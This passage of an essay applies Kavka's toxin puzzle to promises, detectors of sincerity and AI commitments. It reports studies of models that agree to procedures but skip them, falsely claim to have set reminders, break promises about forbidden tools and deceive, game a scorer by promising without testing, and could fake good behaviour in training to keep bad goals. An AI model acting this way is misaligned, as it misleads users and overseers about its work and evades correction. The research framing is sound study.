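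Choosers who had made a promise and kept the same partner rolled 73 per cent of the time. Those who had made a promise but were switched to a partner with a promise from another student rolled only 54 per cent of the time, although their estimates of what their partner expected did not differ significantly. If the new partner had received no promise from anyone, they rolled 52 per cent of the time. So the choosers were responding to having given their word to a particular person, as we would expect if a promise gives that person a claim. Vanberg allows that expectations may also matter, because choosers who thought their partner expected a roll were more likely to roll.

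An experiment in *Promises on the go* comes closer to the toxin case, because the participants had the money before they had to pay. Students near a university cafeteria could take €1 with no conditions, or take €4 and promise to return €2 in a sealed envelope at the exit. Nobody could trace an envelope to a student, so someone who meant to break the promise had the most to gain by making it. Yet 63 per cent returned at least €2. In a control group that received €4 and could freely choose whether to return any of it, only 22 per cent returned money.

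The word "promise" may not matter much. In a second experiment, 54 per cent of students who promised to post a card within a week did so, compared with 52 per cent of those who made the same commitment without the word.

Online workers in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* kept between 61 and 98 per cent of their costly promises, depending on the study. Other people underestimated these rates by 20 to 40 per cent. If farmers are equally pessimistic, some will refuse to help neighbours who would have helped them in return.

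These experiments show that people often pay to keep their word after the benefit is secure, but not that anyone can form an intention for the sake of a reward, because the participants received their money, or their chance of it, whether or not they were sincere.

### What an imperfect detector does

In real life, people judge sincerity from faces, messages and past conduct, and they make mistakes. Wapner gives separate rates for a detector's failures to recognise a sincere person and its failures to catch a pretender. Let s, the sensitivity, be the chance that the detector recognises a sincere intention, and let p, the specificity, be the chance that it catches a pretender. (Wapner swaps these names because his test looks for lies.) Let M be the reward and C the loss from doing the act.

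Someone who sincerely intends to act, and follows through, can expect sM − C. Someone who only pretends can expect (1 − p)M. Sincerity pays better than pretending if

sM − C > (1 − p)M,

which is the same as

(s + p − 1)M > C.

If the detector is no better than chance, s + p equals 1 and sincerity brings only the disadvantages of the act. The first row below uses Wapner's figures. The next three use an accuracy of 70 or 80 per cent, the ends of the range he gives for existing lie detection. The last two are for the farmers again, with accuracies of 75 and 90 per cent.

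| Reward M | Cost C | s | p | Sincere, with follow-through | Pretending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $10,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | $690,000 | $300,000 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | $750 | $1,250 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $1,500 | $500 |

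Even a poor detector makes sincerity the better choice if the reward is much larger than the burden of following through, but the detector has to be good when the two are close, as they often are between neighbours. With the farmers' figures, s and p must add up to more than 1.6.

This bears on a dispute between Gauthier and Parfit. Gauthier once held that people are too transparent to deceive others successfully, but later gave up the claim. Parfit thinks Gauthier's argument for being trustworthy still needs it, because otherwise it would be better to seem trustworthy and break your word when it suited you. The calculation suggests that the argument needs only a weaker claim, that deception succeeds rarely enough for (s + p − 1)M to exceed C. Meeting this condition makes it worthwhile to be someone who follows through, but does not establish whether following through is rational.

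Someone offering a reward could also fine everyone who claims to have the intention but fails the test, which would include some sincere people. With a fine of F, the condition becomes (s + p − 1)(M + F) > C, so the fine has the same effect on the comparison as raising the reward by F. In the third row of the table, a fine of $10,000 would leave sincere people with an expected gain of $1,000 and pretenders with an expected loss of $1,000.

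None of this makes the intention easier to form. Wapner concludes that a rational person will end up pretending, even when the figures favour sincerity. Pretending is also a problem for whoever pays the rewards. Suppose 1,000 people claim to intend to drink the toxin, only 50 are sincere, and the detector is as accurate as in the first row. It will pass 45 of the sincere people and 190 of the pretenders, so about four-fifths of the rewards will go to pretenders.

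### Giving people a reason to act

Giving people a reason to act is usually more practical than rewarding them for an intention. You can pay them for the act, penalize them for not acting, or rely on a general habit of keeping one's word. The table shows what each option would involve and whether Kavka's rules allow it.

| | Toxin | Farmers | Kavka's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the act | You receive more than $10,000 after drinking | You receive more than $3,000 after helping | The billionaire pays only for intending, so this is a different offer |
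| Penalise not acting | You lose more than $10,000 if you don't drink | You lose a deposit of more than $3,000 if you don't help | Forbidden |
| Rely on a habit | You drink because you said you would | You help because you said you would | You may promise yourself to drink, but Kavka stipulates that this will not move you |

Paying for the act is the simplest remedy, and it would be far cheaper for the billionaire. Anyone who would want $10,000 to put up with the illness would drink for slightly more than that, and would have no trouble intending to. The payer only has to check whether you drank, which is much easier than checking what you intend. But if the payment comes after the act, you have to trust the payer to hand it over when he already has what he wanted. Unless a third party holds the money, this is the farmers' problem with the roles reversed.

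You lose nothing to a penalty if you do what you said, so a deposit would suit the farmers well. Forfeiting it must be worse than acting, and someone must be able to tell whether you acted. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, the As could not tell a selfish choice from a bad roll of the die, so no penalty could have worked, but promises still made a difference.

The usual way to make sure a threat is carried out is to hand over the decision. Kavka notes that a defender can pass control to people known to be eager to punish, or to a machine programmed to retaliate. Wapner mentions the doomsday machine described by the physicist Herman Kahn, which would respond to a nuclear attack without anyone deciding to. Like Gauthier's couch, such a machine makes the outcome certain by removing the later choice, so it replaces the intention instead of helping anyone form it. It would also remove the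 chance to hold back after a false alarm.

A habit of keeping your word is useful where nobody can check or enforce what you do, and the experiments suggest that many people already have one. The drawback is that you will sometimes keep your word when breaking it would be better for you. You also need to have the habit beforehand, because if you tried to acquire it only to win the million dollars, you would have every reason to drop it once you had been paid.

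The corresponding habit for threats is vengefulness, which a good leader would have to acquire in Kavka's deterrence case. Kavka compares a leader who refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, one who corrupts himself and prevents it, and one who sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails. He thinks we are inclined to admire the last of these leaders most.

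## Rewarding or instructing AI systems to commit

People also ask AI systems for assurances, such as that a system will read every file before reporting or remind someone of an appointment tomorrow. A language model can easily write such an assurance. People disagree about whether anything in the model amounts to an intention to act, but part of the toxin puzzle applies either way. If a system receives its whole reward for committing before the time to act, and the act has a disadvantage, it gains nothing by acting. Kavka's explanation of why you cannot win the prize may not apply to AI systems, because it concerns what people can intend by deliberating.

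### Intention as the reason for a choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts, in a way that applies to AI systems. It distinguishes this from intentions for the future, the kind the billionaire pays for. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome when another act would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

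In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

The formal definition compares policies, which are rules that fix what an agent does in each situation it might observe. Suppose an agent follows policy π and could have followed π′. It intends to cause a set of outcomes Y if

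expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as it would be under π,

and no smaller set meets this condition. The full definition also limits Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice makes the difference.

Ward and colleagues don't discuss the toxin puzzle, but we can infer what their definition implies for it. Suppose a system cares only about money and illness, and the billionaire pays it if its policy includes drinking. Committing and drinking is worth $990,000 to it, and the alternative is to do neither:

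- If we fix the payment, doing neither is worth $1,000,000. The system therefore intends to get the money.
- If we fix the drinking, doing neither is worth −$10,000, so drinking is not its reason for choosing the policy.
- If we fix both, doing neither is worth $990,000, which meets the inequality. But the payment meets it alone, so the drinking drops out.

Even a system that drinks the toxin as planned does not intend to drink it in this sense, because the drinking is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. Such a system would never receive the million dollars if the scanner used this definition, which fits Kavka's view that the money is not a reason to drink.

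The definition covers a single choice of policy. Ward and colleagues say this captures commitment, because choosing a policy also settles the agent's later decisions. But the toxin puzzle depends on your being able to choose again in the afternoon, so a system that cannot revise its policy is more like Gauthier's person strapped to the couch.

### Testing for intention from outside

It is hard to find out what a real AI system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, which is to fix an outcome and see whether the system behaves differently. They prove that this test agrees with the first definition when the agent always maximises expected utility and changes policy only for a definite gain.

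They try the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user reports a possible heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, which is evidence that it intended to get the user medical attention.

The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

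If an AI system is rewarded for committing to an act it otherwise has reason to avoid, we could test why it commits by guaranteeing the reward whether or not it does. If it stops committing, the reward was probably its reason. We could also guarantee that someone else will do the act. If the system still commits, getting the act done was probably not its reason. Neither result would show whether the commitment will last until the time to act.

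Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes another measure, an "intention quotient", for analysing in retrospect whether a system that caused harm acted intentionally. The billionaire could not use such a measure, because he has to pay before the act.

### A plan, a state and an act

A developer or user can reward or request three different things: a stated plan, such as "I will run the tests"; whatever inner state would lead the system to run them; and the later act of running them.

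Research on memory in AI agents already distinguishes having an intention from acting on it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) separately defines an intention that the agent retains, one that is ready to be acted on, and one that the agent has acted on. An agent can retain an intention without being ready to act on it. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents carry out a stored intention at the right later moment. An agent could do well on such a test and still drop an intention once carrying it out had become disadvantageous.

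A model's stated plans may also be poor evidence of its inner states. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares language models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their descriptions of capable AI assistants in general. The self-descriptions did not match the models' behaviour any better than the general ones did, which suggests that models describe themselves using a general picture of how AI systems behave.

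### A coding agent that promises to run its tests

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the full test suite takes six hours to run. The developer's scoring program awards 10 points if the agent's first message promises to run the whole suite. That award is final once the program reads the message. The agent then loses half a point for each hour the tests run.

| | Run the suite | Do not run it |
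|---|---|---|
| Promise to run it | 7 | 10 |
| Do not promise | −3 | 0 |

As with the toxin, skipping the act is better by the same amount in both rows, here 3 points. But the agent can reach the top right-hand cell just by writing the sentence, because the program scores only the stated plan. Kavka's puzzle prevents this by using a scanner that detects the actual intention.

The developer could instead try to reward the commitment itself by monitoring the model's internal activity for signs of it. This would be closer to the billionaire's offer. As with lie detectors for people, a developer using an imperfect monitor would reward some agents that only looked committed. Even if the monitor were perfect, an agent could still drop the plan after being monitored.

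Rewarding the act is easier. If the developer awards 4 points for a log showing that the suite has finished, running the suite leaves the agent 1 point better off. An agent that maximises its score will then run it, and its promise will be true.

The example resembles the toxin puzzle only because the scoring leaves out the benefit of running tests. Suppose the developer also deducts 20 points for a faulty patch, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the suite will reveal a fault the agent can then fix. Running the suite would then save the agent 4 points on average and lose it 3. The user also has a stake, much like the farmer's neighbour, because she may install the patch believing that the agent tested it.

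### What models do after agreeing

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied a similar failure. Users told models to open each of 50 files individually, though the models could also read them in a batch. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each had ten sessions with no added emphasis on the instruction, and none complied in any session. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but never followed it.

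The models could have complied. When Shin took away the tools for batch reading, average compliance rose to about 75 per cent, and in another experiment a single correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions. An explicit ban on batch reading raised compliance to at least 90 per cent in four of the six models, though GPT-4o remained at zero.

Shin blames broken promises on training that rewards a model's text without checking its actions. A supporting theorem shows that if users care about behaviour the reward ignores, a policy with the highest possible reward may serve them worse than another policy with the same reward. The theorem is right, but Shin's conclusion that broken promises are inevitable doesn't follow, because a model could keep its promises and earn the same reward. Predicting that models will break their promises requires a further assumption, such as that the shortcut takes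 less effort, as it does in the coding example because of the running cost.

The results for other tasks fit Shin's explanation only loosely. Models complied in 97 per cent of sessions when asked to record a reason for each decision, but in only 4 per cent when asked to mask personal data before analysing it. Shin thinks training rewards detailed explanations but not doing things in the right order. This is a conjecture, because none of the experiments compares models trained with different rewards.

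Shin also gave people the models' text without the logs of what the models had done. The model had complied in 15 sessions, and the majority of nine raters identified none of them. A developer who wants to reward the act therefore has to check the logs.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in games where a player can gain by breaking a promise. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. With three players, each contributed token returns only half a token to its contributor. A player who has announced that they will contribute all five therefore gains 2.5 tokens by keeping them instead, whatever the others do.

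Across six games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. When a model could gain by departing, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time on average if this would not harm the group, and 38.4 per cent if it would. When the models broke a promise, their written reasoning usually showed little awareness of it.

These figures are weak evidence of whether models keep promises they have chosen to make, because Shi and colleagues told each model what it had supposedly announced and instructed it to maximise its own payoff. A person with the same instructions might reasonably treat the announcement as part of the game. Students who returned money in sealed envelopes, by contrast, had not been told to maximise their own payoff.

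Some evidence comes from outside games. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools, and that the goals developers set in the model's instructions significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour.

### Promises a system cannot keep

A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to do so, because it runs only when the user sends a message. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the term "empty commitment" for a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or software can carry out.

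They wrote or collected 293 requests for things like a reminder about the rent or a report when a program finishes. They gave these to four open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), each with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models worked in five setups: one had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock, and the other three each added a scheduler, a memory or a way to contact human staff. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled the replies.

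With no tools and no information about their limits, the open-weight models failed in 45.9 per cent of replies. They made an empty commitment in 37.2 per cent of replies and falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7 per cent. Tang and colleagues checked the labelling against human judgments and found that it flagged too many replies. After allowing for this, they put the failure rate at 31.5 per cent or more.

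GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies in the same setup, mostly because it explained that it could not do what the user wanted. However, it judged its own replies and ran with slightly different settings.

Adding a scheduler reduced the open-weight models' failure rate to 14.8 per cent. Even then, they sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. This happened with 7.6 per cent of the promises that required the scheduler, excluding replies that mainly asked for details.

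Tang and colleagues also tried three fixes. The table shows how each changed the open-weight models' results, in percentage points. The last column covers refusals of requests that the model could have met.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can do after replying | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
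| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Empty commitments differ from the commitment the billionaire wants. You could easily drink the toxin but have no reason to, whereas a chatbot without a scheduler has a good reason to send the reminder, since the user wants it, but cannot send it. The remedy is to give the chatbot a scheduler or have it honestly refuse, and a larger reward would not help. Failing to use an available scheduler is more like failing to drink, but using the scheduler had no downside in the experiment. The experiment therefore does not show models abandoning a promise because they had already received its benefit.

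### Training in place of deliberation

Kavka's puzzle forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, but AI developers have no need for such a ban. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make behaviour that scored well more likely. The model does not have to consider the score and decide to change.

A developer could therefore score the coding agent on whole tasks, rewarding it only when it both promises to run the tests and runs them. After enough training, the agent might run the tests even when nobody is scoring it. The developer would have produced this disposition much as a hypnotist might make you intend to drink the toxin. In Persson's terms, the benefits of the disposition are reasons to bring it about, and the developer can act on them directly. Telling an agent in its instructions that it will earn points for being committed is closer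 to the billionaire's offer, because the agent then has to respond to the offer.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gives some evidence that training can produce broad dispositions in this way. It compares models trained on reactions that express opposite beliefs, for example about the speaker's own competence. In five training runs with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, those trained on reactions expressing a negative belief about competence answered "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more often than those trained on the positive counterpart. They also stopped more often after being told they were wrong. Whether a belief lies behind these changes in behaviour is a matter of interpretation.

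If the developer scores only the promise, the agent may learn to make promises and skip the tests. Scoring promises and tests together could train the agent to run the suite for six hours even after the user has cancelled the job, so the training would also have to include cases in which the user releases the agent from its promise.

### Agreements with AI systems

An agreement with an AI system is useful only if the other party can rely on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a credible commitment as one that others believe the actor will carry out. Such commitments can support cooperation, as when a system commits to erasing private information that someone shares with it. They can also make extortion and brinkmanship easier and, like the doomsday machine, leave people no way to intervene when the stakes are high.

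*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI systems negotiating with each other could make commitments based on their values. It leaves open how to assess the integrity of such negotiators and how to stop them from falsely claiming to be principled. Until these problems are solved, the other party cannot verify that a negotiator is sincere, just as the billionaire in Kavka's puzzle could not verify an intention without his scanner.

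Some commitments avoid this difficulty because they require nothing new of the system. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) includes a proof that committing to a policy is optimal for a robot that can do so, works with one human, and is designed to preserve that human's power to pursue their goals. If the robot commits to what it would have done anyway, the human can pursue each goal at least as well as before, because the robot behaves the same and the human can plan around it. In the toxin puzzle, the same kind of commitment would be a commitment not to drink the toxin, so it would not earn the billionaire's reward.

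### Acting now to shape a later disposition

A system that knows about training might also try to influence its own dispositions. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports this kind of reasoning in transcripts from evaluations at Apollo Research. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. It did this without being prompted to, and the tasks did not mention training.

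Here the model considers how an act would affect a later state. If behaving well now would help preserve a good disposition, that effect is an ordinary reason to behave well, and there is no such reason to drink the toxin. The case is closer to Pascal's advice to act like a believer.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way. It might behave well throughout training to keep those goals from being changed, then pursue them afterwards. A developer who rewarded good behaviour to instil a good disposition would then get the behaviour without the disposition, and checking the training logs would not reveal the difference.
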